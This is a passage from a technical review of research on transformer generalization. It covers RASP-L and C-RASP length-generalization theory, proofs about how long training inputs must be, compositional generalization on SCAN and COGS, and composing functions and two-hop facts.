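Six hand-picked tasks are limited evidence. More convincingly, researchers could also use the conjecture to identify changes that would help. With index hints, addition in the usual digit order has a RASP-L program, but the program is long because it has to handle carries. Models trained on random sums with these hints could add longer random numbers, but failed when a carry ran through every column. A simpler rule that ignores long chains of carries fits random sums well. When Zhou and colleagues made carry chains of every possible length equally common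 in training, the models generalized to longer sums, even those with the longest chains.

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the conjecture is not fully formal. It doesn't predict how far a model will extrapolate or how varied its training data must be, because finding the shortest program that fits a dataset is probably intractable. The same difficulty makes the conjecture hard to refute, because when a model fails on a task with a short program, an even shorter wrong program may have fitted its training data.

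### A test on generated tasks

*Beyond Memorization* (Cheng, 2025), a master's thesis at the University of Washington, tested the conjecture on automatically generated tasks. Cheng combined RASP-L operations in many ways and, where several programs behaved identically, kept only the shortest. This produced 1,382 tasks, and Cheng tested the 137 with the most varied outputs. Six-layer transformers were almost perfect within the training lengths but scored close to zero on longer inputs. Cheng concludes that the results do not support the conjecture.

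Some models failed only because they did not stop at the right point. In a separate test, Cheng trained models to find the most frequent symbol in an input. Models that wrote the answer once were correct on 98% of inputs with 41 to 50 symbols and 92% of inputs with 91 to 100. Models that had to repeat the answer once for every input symbol got none right in either range. When Cheng cut their outputs at the correct length, their accuracy rose to 93% and 90%. But the same correction helped with only about 13% of the generated tasks.

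The format of the tasks may explain many of the remaining failures. A RASP-L program produces each output symbol at the position of the corresponding input symbol. Cheng's models instead wrote the output after the whole input, so they had to find the matching input position for each new symbol. This can require the arithmetic on positions that RASP-L forbids. The inputs also used only two symbols, so even the simplest program, which returns its input unchanged, became the two-symbol copying task on which Zhou and colleagues had already reported complete failure.

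Inserting unique words as markers, much like index hints, did not improve the models' accuracy, which counts against this explanation. But one of Cheng's operations could look at later positions, which RASP-L does not allow, and the thesis gives conflicting accounts of the training lengths, so it is weak evidence against the conjecture itself. It does show that a short program for one version of a task does not guarantee success on another version.

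### Programs that count

C-RASP, which Yang and Chiang introduced in 2024, is precise enough for mathematical proofs. Its only way of moving information between positions is to count:

$$C(i)=\#[\,j\le i : B(j)\,].$$

A count is the number of positions up to $i$ at which some condition $B$ holds. A program can add and subtract counts, compare them with each other or with constants, and use the results as conditions for further counts. A transformer can do the same with an attention head that gives every token equal weight. The head returns a fraction instead of a count, but two counts at the same position can still be compared because both are divided by $i$.

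The following program checks whether brackets are balanced. It is a simplified version of one in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*:

1. At each position, subtract the number of closing brackets so far from the number of opening brackets so far. Call the difference $D(i)$.
2. Count the positions at which $D(i)$ is negative.
3. Accept the string if this count is zero and the final difference is also zero.

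On the string "())(", it computes:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | ( | ) | ) | ( |
| Opening brackets so far | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Closing brackets so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Difference | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The final difference is zero, so a rule that only compared the totals would accept the string. The program rejects it because the difference is negative at position 3, where a closing bracket has no matching opening bracket. The program works at every length and needs two rounds of counting, which correspond to two layers. The original version also requires the difference to stay at or below 4, which limits nesting to four levels.

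C-RASP has no program for parity, because it cannot distinguish odd counts from even ones in general. It also has no program for matching two kinds of brackets nested to any depth, a task that requires tracking which kind to close next.

### What an ideal learner would learn

*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang et al., 2025) proved part of the RASP-L conjecture. The proof assumes an idealized learner that receives the correct answer for every input up to some length and picks the simplest transformer that fits those answers. If the task has a C-RASP program, this learner generalizes to every length once the longest training inputs exceed some finite length.

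The proof works by elimination. Only finitely many candidates are at least as simple as the correct solution, and each wrong one fails on at least one input. Once the training inputs are long enough to include such an input for each wrong candidate, the learner cannot choose any of them. Two functions can agree up to length $T$ and differ beyond it, but a preference for simple functions limits how large $T$ can be.

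This also requires limits on how the transformer uses position. *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* (Izzo, Nichani and Lee, 2025) explains that the theorem assumes absolute position vectors repeat after a fixed number of tokens, and that any other positional effect depends only on the distance between tokens and vanishes beyond a fixed distance. Without these limits, a model could have a special rule for position 1,000,001 that no shorter input would reveal.

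Ordinary training uses only a sample of the possible inputs, and gradient descent may not find the simplest solution. The theorem also doesn't specify how long the training inputs must be.

### How long the training inputs must be

Later papers study this length as the smallest $N$ for which two models that agree on every input up to length $N$ must also agree on all longer inputs.

For some shallow transformers, Izzo and colleagues calculate such a length by showing that a short input can stand in for a long one. Suppose a one-layer model without positional information reads 7,000 *a*'s and 3,000 *b*'s. Its attention computes a weighted average that depends only on the last symbol and the proportions of the two letters, so a string of seven *a*'s and three *b*'s with the same last symbol gives the same output. If two such models agree on the short string, they must also agree on the long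 one. When a short string can only approximate the proportions, the models may agree on it and still differ slightly on the long input.

For one-layer models with limited numerical precision, the required training length grows with the vocabulary size, the size of the weights and the desired accuracy. The training inputs must also be long enough for rounding to remove all but the highest-scoring tokens from attention. In the worst case, that length is exponential in the number of bits of precision. For two-layer models with exact arithmetic, the bound on training length can grow exponentially with the size of the first layer's weights. In experiments with small one- and two-layer models, the error levelled off as test inputs got longer, at a lower value for models trained on longer inputs.

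No such calculation is possible for C-RASP programs in general. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* proves that from two layers on, no algorithm can compute a sufficient training length from the size of the program. The proof relies on the fact that counting can check multiplication. The string

xxx zzz y ZZZ Y zzz y ZZZ Y

encodes 3 × 2 = 6, because it contains three *x*'s, two *y*'s and six *z*'s. The capital letters help the program check that every block of *z*'s has as many letters as the block of *x*'s.

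A C-RASP program can combine such checks to accept exactly those strings that encode a whole-number solution to a given polynomial equation. Yuri Matiyasevich proved that no algorithm can decide for every such equation whether a solution exists. A sufficient training length therefore cannot be computable, because if it were, an algorithm could decide this by running the program on every string up to that length. If the program rejected them all, it would agree with a program that always rejects, and the guarantee would extend this agreement to all longer strings, so the equation would have no solution.

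This is consistent with Huang and colleagues' theorem, because a sufficient length still exists for every program size. That length grows faster than any computable function of the size, so two such models could agree on all strings up to any length computed in advance from their size and still disagree on a longer one. This is the worst case, and particular programs may be much easier to tell apart. Chen, Ma and Li had earlier computed bounds for some two-layer programs, but excluded programs with constants such as the 4 in the bracket example.

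The result applies to transformers that do not round numbers inside attention. Transformers that do round there, as real computers do, can count only up to a fixed limit. For these, the same paper proves that a computable length is sufficient, though it can be exponential in the size of the model. For example, the number one million takes only 20 bits to write, but a program that accepts only a string of exactly one million *a*'s gives the same answers on all shorter strings as a program that rejects everything.

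### A few long strings or many short ones

Henry and colleagues also study transformers that have no positional encoding and round inside attention. They calculate a length $C$ such that two models that give the same output on every string of up to $C$ symbols give the same output on all strings. In such a model, each new symbol either changes nothing or adds to what the model has detected about the string, such as whether an *a* has come before a *b*. For any two models, at most $C$ symbols in a string can cause such a change. If the models' outputs differ on a long string, deleting the symbols that changed nothing leaves a string of at most $C$ symbols on which they also differ.

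Real training sets contain only a sample of the possible strings, so Henry and colleagues also calculate how many random examples are enough. Their idealized learner chooses at random among all the weights that fit the training data. With an alphabet of $s$ symbols, each new symbol has a chance of at least $1/s$ of causing the next change. The number of examples that guarantees a given accuracy is therefore inversely proportional to

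$$\Pr\big[\text{Bin}(K,1/s)\ge C\big],$$

the probability of at least $C$ successes in $K$ independent attempts, where $K$ is the maximum training length.

For two symbols and $C=20$, this probability is about one in a million at a training length of 20, but 56% at a length of 40. Doubling the length therefore reduces the number of examples the bound requires by a factor of about 590,000. Making the strings much longer than 40 would reduce the remaining number by less than half.

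Experiments with ordinary training showed a similar pattern. In one task, a model had to detect whether all 15 letters of an alphabet had occurred in a string five times as long as those in training. It needed substantially fewer examples when the training strings were longer. But the constants in the theory are too large to give realistic training lengths for actual models. These transformers are also less capable than C-RASP, since they cannot determine whether a string of arbitrary length has more *a*'s than *b*'s.

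### Seven theories on the same tasks

Altabaa and colleagues compared the predictions of C-RASP and six other theories with the performance of trained transformers. For length generalization, they trained on input sizes from 8 to 32 and tested up to 256. They trained 27 configurations, pairing each of three model sizes with each of nine positional encodings, and used five random seeds per configuration. They counted a task as solved if at least one run stayed above 90% at every test size, on a scale where guessing scores zero.

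Each theory simplifies transformers in a different way:

| Theory | Simplified description of a transformer | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Star-free languages | each attention head selects one earlier token | 10 of 16 |
| AC⁰ | a circuit of fixed depth with AND, OR and NOT gates | 8 of 16 |
| TC⁰ | the same, with gates that can also take weighted votes | 8 of 16 |
| C-RASP | a program that counts earlier tokens | 13 of 16 |
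| Massively parallel computation | machines that exchange limited messages in a few rounds | 8 of 16 |
| BAPO | a limited flow of information from earlier to later tokens | 8 of 16 |
| Sensitivity | a learner that struggles when single bits often change the answer | 5 of 6 |

The sensitivity theory covers only functions of bits, so it applied to six of these tasks. Most of the theories did no better than always predicting failure, which would have been correct for 10 of the 16 tasks. C-RASP was correct for 13, with eight of its nine predictions of failure and five of its seven predictions of success borne out.

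The test for success was generous, and one of C-RASP's correct predictions depended on it. C-RASP predicts that transformers can extrapolate on a single kind of bracket nested to any depth, but only one of the 135 runs on this task did so, using NoPE and a start token. If that run had failed, C-RASP would have scored 12, and always predicting failure would have scored 11.

Two of C-RASP's three errors also involved brackets. It predicted success on brackets nested at most four deep, with either one or two kinds of bracket, but no run extrapolated to the longest inputs. The program for one kind of bracket differs from the one for unlimited nesting only by an added upper limit. The existence of a short program therefore doesn't guarantee that training will find it.

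The third error was on one-hop induction, the lookup that an induction head performs. C-RASP predicted failure, but five of the 27 configurations extrapolated. Ordinary attention can search for a token by its content, while C-RASP can only count tokens. Altabaa and colleagues prove that, for one family of lookup tasks, C-RASP programs must grow at least in proportion to $2^m/m$ as the size parameter $m$ increases, while a single attention head needs a width proportional only to $m$. RASP-L, which was not among the seven theories, includes an operation for this kind of lookup.

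Theories in which attention selects only a few tokens made the opposite mistake. They predicted that transformers would fail to decide whether a string has more ones than zeros, but transformers extrapolated on this task, which they can solve by averaging over all the tokens. Altabaa and colleagues conclude that a good theory has to include both averaging and search by content.

No positional encoding extrapolated on every task, and none of the seven theories explains why. Wave-based encodings extrapolated when the model had to look up a list item by its position, relative encodings extrapolated on one-hop induction, and only NoPE extrapolated on brackets nested to any depth.

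Parity shows that a correct prediction can rest on the wrong explanation. Theories based on star-free languages, AC⁰ and C-RASP all predict that transformers will fail on parity, because the simplified transformers they describe cannot compute it. In a separate experiment, Altabaa and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer on eight-bit strings and did not test it on longer ones. Even with 65,536 training examples, its accuracy on the training data was only 49.7% to 59.1% across five seeds. A network could memorize all 256 strings of this length, so the problem was in the training. This fits the sensitivity theory better, since that theory is about what transformers can learn. The difficulty depends on the set-up, though, because fine-tuned language models had earlier learned parity on 30-bit strings when the number of ones was within the range seen in training.

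Altabaa and colleagues also tested five pretrained language models on inputs of up to 128 items, with reasoning switched off. On the largest inputs, the models reliably solved only two kinds of task: checking whether every bit in a list is a one, and checking whether a particular link occurs in a network. They failed to determine whether ones outnumber zeros, a task that small transformers trained from scratch had learned. C-RASP's predictions matched the pretrained models' results on 12 of 17 tasks, but always predicting failure would have matched on 15.

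GPT-5 is an older model than the GPT-5.5 used in the copying tests, but with reasoning switched on it solved most of the tasks up to 128 items. The exceptions were brackets, binary addition, and looking up three bits to check whether all were ones. Altabaa and colleagues attribute the bracket failures to the unusual answer format, which required the model to list every symbol that could come next at each position. The seven theories describe a single pass through the network, so these results don't contradict them. A transformer that writes out enough steps can in theory carry out any computation.

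## New sentence structures in SCAN and COGS

Transformers trained on small sets of artificial sentences often misinterpret new sentences made of familiar parts. They handle familiar words in new roles better than familiar phrases in new roles. Recent experiments suggest that much of this difference comes from the training data, which contain hundreds of nouns but only a few kinds of noun phrase. When researchers added other kinds of phrase, accuracy on one difficult test case rose from about 2% to 92%, although the tested combination never occurred in training.

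### Commands in SCAN

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, introduced SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands that a network has to translate into sequences of actions. The commands combine 13 words and the answers combine 6 actions. For example, "jump around left after walk twice" works as follows:

1. "Walk twice" means WALK WALK.
2. "Jump left" means LTURN JUMP, a left turn and a jump. "Jump around left" repeats this four times, so that the agent turns a full circle.
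3. "After" puts the second part first, so the answer is WALK WALK LTURN JUMP LTURN JUMP LTURN JUMP LTURN JUMP.

A network that has learned what each word does can translate every command, including those it never received in training. Lake and Baroni tested this with three ways of dividing the commands:

| Training commands | Test commands | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A random 80% | The other 20% | 99.8% |
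| Up to 22 actions | 24 to 48 actions | 20.8% |
| "Jump" only by itself, other verbs in every pattern | "Jump" in longer commands | very low |

All of these networks were recurrent, so the results are not evidence about transformers. The random division is also an easy test. Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, suspect that it requires only new combinations of words in positions where those words already occurred. On the longer sequences, the networks failed partly because they stopped at the wrong point, as transformers later did. When Lake and Baroni supplied the correct output length, the best network's accuracy rose to 60.2%.

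In the "jump" test, the networks could translate "run twice" and "jump" but not "jump twice". *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) attributes this to the training data, where "jump" never occurs with another word. A rule that treats "jump" as a complete command fits these data as well as the intended rule does.

*Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argues that a high score on SCAN does not necessarily show strong generalization. The actions in an answer depend little on each other, so a simple model can do well without composing anything in an interesting way.

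### Words and phrases in new roles in COGS

Kim and Linzen (2020), in *COGS*, moved the test closer to ordinary language. The network reads an English sentence and writes its meaning as a logical formula. For "A hedgehog ate the cake", the formula is:

`*cake(x4); hedgehog(x1) AND eat.agent(x2, x1) AND eat.theme(x2, x4)`

The number in each variable is the position of a word in the sentence, counting from zero. The hedgehog, x1, is the agent of the eating, and the cake, x4, is its theme, the thing that the hedgehog eats. The asterisk stands for "the".

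The training set has 24,155 examples, and the generalization test has 1,000 sentences for each of 21 cases. Eighteen cases test lexical generalization, in which a known word has a new role. The other three test structural generalization, in which a known phrase has a new role or nests more deeply. For example:

| | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical | A **hedgehog** ate the cake. | The baby liked the **hedgehog**. |
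| Structural | Noah ate **the cake on the plate**. | **The cake on the table** burned. |

In the COGS training data, "hedgehog" appears only as a subject, and phrases such as "on the plate" follow only objects. *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) describes lexical generalization as filling fixed templates. A network can reuse the formula for "The baby liked the cat" and replace "cat" with "hedgehog", but it has no template for "The cake on the table burned", where "on the table" follows the subject.

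The other two structural cases test models on clauses or prepositional phrases nested 3 to 12 deep, after training on depths of up to 2. Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026) point out in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* that the deeper formulas need variable names that never occurred in training, which makes these cases practically impossible to solve.

Kim and Linzen trained small transformers and LSTMs with about 10 million parameters. The models' average accuracy was 96% to 99% on new sentences of the kinds seen in training but only 16% to 35% on the generalization test. Generalization accuracy also varied considerably between seeds. Structural cases were harder than lexical ones.

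These early scores understated what transformers could do. Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *The Devil is in the Detail*, raised them by changing training settings and encoding relative positions. But a model can fail all three structural cases in COGS and still average 86%, so a higher overall score doesn't show that it handles new structures. *ReCOGS* (2023) reports that almost no model at the time was making progress on some of the COGS cases. Moisio and colleagues trained transformers on the original data, and the models scored 0.0% on sentences with a prepositional phrase in the subject.

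### Whether the architecture is unsuited

Kim and Linzen concluded that higher accuracy would require an architecture with a stronger bias towards structure. One way to test this is to keep the architecture fixed and change the data. Wold, Charpentier and Simon (2025) did this in *Systematic Generalization in Language Models Scales with Information Entropy*, using a modified SCAN with eight verbs. Every command joined two shorter commands with "and" or "after". One verb, for example "jump", never occurred in the first half of an "and" command in training but always did in the test. For "after" commands, the same was true of the second half.

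The researchers then varied which verbs occurred in the other half. They measured this variety by its entropy,

$$H=-\sum_v p(v)\log_2 p(v),$$

where $p(v)$ is the share of commands with verb $v$ in that half. If the verb there is always "jump", $H$ is 0. If all eight verbs are equally common, $H$ is 3.

Transformers were almost perfect at high entropy but did poorly at $H=1$. At $H=2$, accuracy was close to 100% when all eight verbs occurred, even though "jump" made up about 63% of verb occurrences, but only about 80% with four equally common verbs. Changing the number of different training commands from 3,000 to 6,000 made little difference, and neither did changing the size of the model. An and Du (2026), in *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model*, also found that adding layers had little effect on SCAN-like commands.

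Wold and colleagues also tested a network built to treat all verbs as interchangeable, and it solved the task at every entropy level, even zero. Ordinary transformers can use a verb in a new position too, but they need more varied data than a network with this rule built in. The experiment tested only a word in a new position, so it does not show whether more varied data also helps with new structures.

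### Whether the training data determine the answer

A second explanation is that the test requires the network to guess something its training data do not determine. *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference* (Geiger et al., 2019) makes this precise with an imaginary learner that builds up the meaning of each sentence in steps and memorizes the result of every step, like a lookup table. A training set is fair if it includes every step this learner needs for the test sentences.

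Moisio and colleagues apply this definition to COGS, where one step combines a subject with a verb phrase. "The hedgehog" and "the baby" have formulas of the same form, so the learner can process a new noun as a subject. "The cake on the table" has a formula of a different form, which never entered this step in training. All three structural cases are unfair by this definition.

Jabbar and colleagues went further in 2025, arguing that the case with a prepositional phrase in the subject is not well-posed. They found that this case became easier when the training set included some examples of it, and that a lexical case became harder when the tested word no longer behaved like other words of its class. Moisio and colleagues reply that these results show only that some cases are harder than others. They also note that Geiger and colleagues call their condition sufficient for fairness in one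 place and a minimal requirement in another. If it is only sufficient, a test that violates it may still be fair.

They also argue that people can understand a long, complicated subject of a kind they have never read before, so researchers can reasonably expect the same of a network. But those people have already read many other complex subjects, whereas the COGS training set contains none. All of its sentences fit a grammar in which "on the table" can follow only objects.

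Geiger and colleagues are therefore right that the data permit another answer, but the same is true of most tests of length generalization, including long addition. It is more useful to ask what additional data would lead a network to the intended answer without revealing it.

### Too few kinds of structure

*ReCOGS* looked for the cause in incidental details of the formulas. In training, prepositional phrases never occur near the start of a sentence, so they never come first in a formula or involve the lowest variable numbers. Adding filler words and moving some objects to the front broke these patterns and raised accuracy on the subject case from 0% to 20.5%.

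*ReCOGS* also added participial phrases, such as "a man painting the spaceship". Accuracy rose to 24.7% when these phrases had their own label in the formulas and to 82.7% when they shared the label for prepositional phrases. Moisio and colleagues object that a shared label makes "painting" equivalent to a preposition for the network. The training data then already contain the supposedly missing structure, so the task tests lexical rather than structural generalization.

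To find out why the phrases helped even with their own label, Moisio and colleagues repeated the experiment and then removed them from objects:

| Label for participial phrases | In subjects and objects | In subjects only |
|---|---|---|
| Their own | 32.0% | 0.2% |
| Shared with prepositional phrases | 83.8% | 81.8% |

When participial phrases had their own label, having them in subjects helped only if they also occurred in objects, alongside prepositional phrases. The network could then learn that both kinds of phrase fit the same slots. This suggests that position was not the main problem, since participial phrases in subjects should otherwise have been enough.

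Moisio and colleagues call the relevant property type diversity: the number of different ways in which the training data build a given type of phrase. COGS has about 400 nouns but only three kinds of noun phrase, namely names, simple phrases such as "a cat", and phrases such as "a cat on a mat". The researchers added more kinds one after another, in a slightly different formula format. They never put a prepositional phrase in a subject. The table gives average accuracy on that case over 12 seeds:

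| Added to the training data, cumulatively | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Only more sentences of the original kinds | 1.7% |
| Participial phrases in subjects | 6.2% |
| Participial phrases in objects | 16.8% |
| Adjectives | 26.0% |
| Relative clauses ("a mouse that walked") | 55.4% |
| Plurals | 69.3% |
| New verb tenses | 73.3% |
| Two artificial kinds of noun phrase | 92.4% |

Dataset size is not the reason, since models trained on the dataset in the first row, which has 60% more examples than the original COGS, scored no better. New tenses add no new kinds of noun phrase and made little difference, as the hypothesis predicts. Results still varied widely between seeds, with a standard deviation of 18 points after relative clauses were added. The last step is also weaker evidence than the others because the artificial phrases, such as "the dog a2 a deck", have the same word order as "the dog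 on a deck", and their formulas differ mainly in the label.

Moisio and colleagues made 120 versions of SCAN to compare words and structures directly. At each of three levels, one item occurred in training only in its simplest form: the verb "jump", the pattern "opposite", and an artificial instruction to rearrange three shorter commands. They added as many as 90 other verbs, 90 other patterns and 16 other rearrangements, but kept the training sets about the same size.

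With little variety at the relevant level, accuracy was about 0% to 3%. With much more, it rose to roughly 60% to 90% and did not differ significantly between the verb and the two structures. Variety at the other levels could raise or lower accuracy. For example, with 90 additional verbs, accuracy on "jump" fell from 93% to 76% when the researchers also added 90 patterns, probably because each verb then had fewer examples.

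These experiments are good evidence that structural generalization looked harder partly because the datasets had a wider variety of words than of sentence structures. On SLOG, an extension of COGS with more structural cases, adding variety through new phrases, tenses and formula formats raised average accuracy from 27.7% to 47.7%, but accuracy on relative clauses in subjects rose only from 0.0% to 1.8%.

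Incidental details of the formulas continued to affect the models' output. For questions such as "Whom did a boy return a jacket to?", models wrote the question mark that stands for the unknown person more than once in 63.2% of answers. This fell to 18.1% when the formulas listed the jacket before the roles.

### Larger scale, meta-learning and decomposition

Larger training sets usually contain more kinds of sentence. *-CFQ* (2020), which tests models on questions about a database, found that more training data kept helping, but compositional generalization remained difficult at every dataset size. *A Survey on Compositional Generalization in Applications* (2023) describes a study of model size by Qiu and colleagues on tasks like COGS. Larger fine-tuned models did the same as smaller ones or worse. Models that learned from examples in the prompt improved with size but still did worse than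 smaller fine-tuned models.

Redhardt and colleagues are more optimistic in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*. However, Moisio and colleagues cite that paper among studies that found networks can represent the parts of a task separately without combining them correctly. In the experiments that kept variety constant, adding examples made no difference. Larger scale therefore probably helps mainly when it adds related combinations, and it may also add the missing ones.

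Meta-learning trains a network on many small tasks so that it learns how to learn new ones. Lake and Baroni used this method in 2023 to train a transformer on 100,000 artificial grammars. The meanings of the made-up words changed from one grammar to the next, so the network had to infer them from examples in its input. For example, if "dax" means a green circle, "dax fep" means three green circles and "zup" means a red circle, then "zup fep" must mean three red circles. *Compositional-ARC* (Mondorf, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports that the network learned to interpret new instructions in new grammars about as systematically as people do. On SCAN and COGS, though, Lake and Baroni tested it only on lexical generalization.

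Mondorf and colleagues applied the method to puzzles with coloured shapes on a grid. An object's shape, its colour and the presence of a certain neighbour each triggered a change, such as a rotation. Each puzzle included examples of single changes and of pairs, and the network had to apply all three at once. Its accuracy averaged 86.7% over four data splits. Without the examples of pairs, accuracy fell to 21.0%.

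General-purpose models from 2024 and early 2025 got less than 3% right in the main test, but they had no special training on these puzzles. Meta-learning makes new combinations easier by giving a network thousands of chances to practise combining parts, but this does not show that ordinary training would produce the same ability.

Prompting by decomposition changes only the instructions, asking a language model to split a problem into smaller ones, solve them and join the results. For the SCAN command above, a model could translate "walk twice" and "jump around left" separately and then put them in the right order. No single step has to handle the whole new command, much as a scratchpad divides a long sum into columns. This avoids the difficult combination rather than teaching the model to handle it in one step. If the prompt also shows how to split the problem, it supplies part of the solution.

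### What pretrained models may have seen

Jabbar and colleagues found that pretrained language models had no trouble with prepositional phrases in subjects. But ordinary English has many sentences like "The man in the corner laughed", so the structure was not new to them. For these models, the test measures only lexical generalization. SCAN and COGS have also been public for years, so the test sentences themselves may be in a newer model's training data.

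Vegner and colleagues argue that judging whether a model recombines parts systematically requires knowing the contexts in which it encountered those parts. Researchers rarely have this information for commercial models. Low scores are ambiguous too, because a model may understand a sentence and still make mistakes in an unfamiliar formula format.

A more controlled approach is to leave a construction out of the training text. Moisio and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Misra and Mahowald that did this with phrases like "a beautiful five days". Related phrases, such as "the beautiful five days", helped the models generalize to the missing construction. Moisio and colleagues suspect that these phrases helped more because they closely resemble the missing ones than because the training data was varied.

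## Combining functions and facts learned separately

Transformers can usually combine functions or facts that they learned separately if they write down the intermediate result. When they have to answer directly, they mostly fail, and some of their successes have a simpler explanation than combination. A new sequence of functions may compute the same result as a sequence seen in training, or training may have linked the start of a question directly to its answer.

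### New orders of familiar functions

In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to apply a sequence of functions to a six-letter string. The input named the functions and then gave the string. Direct models learned to write only the final result, while step-by-step models also wrote the string each function produced.

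One version of the task used six string functions. Sort puts the letters in alphabetical order, filter keeps only the vowels, mode returns the most frequent letter, and shift replaces each letter with the next one in the alphabet. Concatenate joins two strings, and union joins them without repeated letters. The other version used six random one-to-one maps, which replace each letter according to a fixed table.

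No function occurred twice in a sequence, so there were 30 possible sequences of two functions and 720 of six. For each length, the researchers trained the models on 80% of the sequences and tested them on the rest.

With the random maps, direct models learned the training sequences but got every new sequence wrong, regardless of length. Step-by-step models were nearly perfect. With the string functions, direct models got many new sequences right, and they did better with four to six functions than with two. This would be surprising if they applied the functions one after another, because longer sequences leave more room for error. Networks with 12 layers instead of three showed the same pattern.

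A direct model can fit the training data for the random maps by memorizing a separate letter table for each ordered pair of maps. For 24 training pairs, that takes 24 × 26 = 624 entries, compared with 156 for the six maps themselves. But the 24 tables don't help with a new pair.

### Different sequences with the same result

The string functions allow another shortcut, because two different sequences can produce the same output:

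| Sequence | banana | pepper |
|---|---|---|
| Filter, then mode, then sort | aaa → a → a | ee → e → e |
| Mode, then sort, then filter | a → a → a | p → p → nothing |

These two sequences give the same result whenever the most frequent letter is a vowel. A model that learned one of them in training can therefore often answer the other correctly without combining anything. Pruthi and colleagues call this composition equivalence. Some sequences, such as sort and mode applied in either order, give the same result on every string.

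To remove such overlaps, the researchers compared all the sequences of six functions on 1,000 random inputs. They linked any two that gave the same output on at least 1% of the inputs, then grouped linked sequences together. Direct models got almost nothing right when no group appeared in both training and test, but they got 70% to 80% right when training included a sequence from the same group as each test sequence.

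The 1% threshold is strict, and looser ones gave a very different impression:

| Minimum agreement that counts as equivalent | Accuracy with no shared groups | Accuracy with all groups shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 70% |
| 25% | 8% | 73% |
| 50% | 28% | 84% |
| 75% | 68% | 88% |
| 95% | 84% | 91% |

A benchmark that removed only near-identical sequences would therefore make direct models look good at composition.

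The strict split may exaggerate the effect somewhat. Some groups consist mostly of sequences with the same last two functions, so moving a whole group into the test set also removes those endings from training. The random maps are cleaner evidence because the researchers split those sequences at random. When they added a function that leaves the string unchanged, direct models became near perfect on the random maps too. Most test sequences then had equivalents in training, because moving this function elsewhere in the sequence doesn't change the result.

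Pruthi and colleagues found a similar effect when they fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to predict the output of short programs. Accuracy on a program rose substantially if the fine-tuning data included other programs that computed the same function, and only slightly otherwise. Replacing the function names with random strings made no difference. The programs also varied in other ways, so the shared function may not explain the whole gain.

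### Module coverage

Module coverage is the extent to which each function occurs in the same positions, and next to the same functions, in training and in the test. Pruthi and colleagues measure the mismatch in positions as

$$D_{\text{pos}}=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\sum_{f}P_{\text{test}}(f,j)\,\ln\frac{P_{\text{test}}(f,j)}{P_{\text{train}}(f,j)},$$

where $k$ is the number of functions in a sequence and $P(f,j)$ is the share of sequences with function $f$ in position $j$. If two functions are equally common in a position in both sets, that position adds 0 to the sum. If one of them fills it in 90% of training sequences but only 10% of test sequences, it adds 1.76. A similar measure covers neighbouring pairs.

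As the mismatch in positions grew, accuracy fell steadily for both direct and step-by-step models. Part of the drop occurred because strongly biased sampling left as few as 50 different training sequences instead of 360. After the researchers allowed for this, the effect of position was smaller for the string functions but still clear. With the random maps, unfamiliar pairs had little effect on accuracy unless a pair was missing from training altogether.

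Models that write intermediate results therefore don't need equivalent sequences, but they still need coverage. They also don't always follow their own steps. With the string functions, they sometimes wrote wrong intermediate results and then a correct final one. With the random maps, which offer no such shortcut, the final result was right exactly as often as the full sequence of steps.

Ramesh, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers*, had earlier found that intermediate outputs help with new combinations, and that a biased order of functions in training makes some combinations fail. Both findings agree with the later work. But the direct models in the 2023 paper had limited success with random maps, while those in the later work had none. Pruthi and colleagues think this is because Ramesh and colleagues averaged accuracy over training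 and test sequences, and padded short sequences with a function that does nothing, which makes some sequences equivalent.

### Two-hop questions without written steps

Models may also have to combine facts they learned separately. A model that has learned "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964" should be able to work out when Barack's wife was born. This is a two-hop question, and Michelle is the bridge entity that connects the facts. A model that writes "Michelle" first can do the two lookups one at a time, while one that answers directly has to do both in a single pass through its layers.

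Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on 40,000 made-up facts of this kind about 2,000 entities. Every fact appeared on its own in the training data, which also included many of the two-hop questions built from 95% of the facts. The other 5% appeared only on their own, like the verb "jump" in SCAN.

After about 14,000 steps, the network had fitted its training data but correctly answered at most 9.2% of new questions about the 95%. With around 50 times as much training, it answered almost all of them correctly. Researchers call this delayed generalization grokking. On questions built from the other 5%, accuracy stayed at zero even after 2 million steps.

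The ratio of two-hop questions to single facts determined how soon the network generalized. At 18 questions per fact, it reached 96.7% accuracy on new questions before it had finished fitting the training data. A larger dataset with the same ratio made no difference. Larger networks needed fewer training steps to generalize but still failed on the isolated facts.

### The layer-order explanation

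To find out how the trained network answered, Wang and colleagues checked which token each internal vector would produce if it went straight to the output. They also replaced single vectors with vectors from other inputs and recorded whether the answer changed. For "Barack, wife, born in", the process looks like this:

1. The lower layers look up Barack's wife. By layer 5, the vector at the word "wife" represents Michelle.
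2. The vector at "born in" still represents "born in".
3. The layers above combine the two vectors and look up 1964.

Michelle's year of birth must therefore be available in the upper layers. The network stores single facts in its lower layers, and training leads it to store another copy higher up only if the fact also serves as the second step of a training question. For the isolated facts, layer 5 still represented the correct bridge entity, but the next lookup failed.

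The same mechanism may explain why generalization comes late. With 7.2 questions per fact, a network that memorizes everything has to store about 314,000 items. A network that looks up two facts in a row needs at most two copies of each fact, or 80,000 items. The network memorizes first, but weight decay gradually favours the solution that stores less, and stronger weight decay sped up the switch to generalization.

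A comparison task supports this account. When asked which of two people is older, the network also generalized to isolated facts. It can look up both ages at the same time in the lower layers, so it doesn't need copies of the facts in the higher layers.

### Sharing layers

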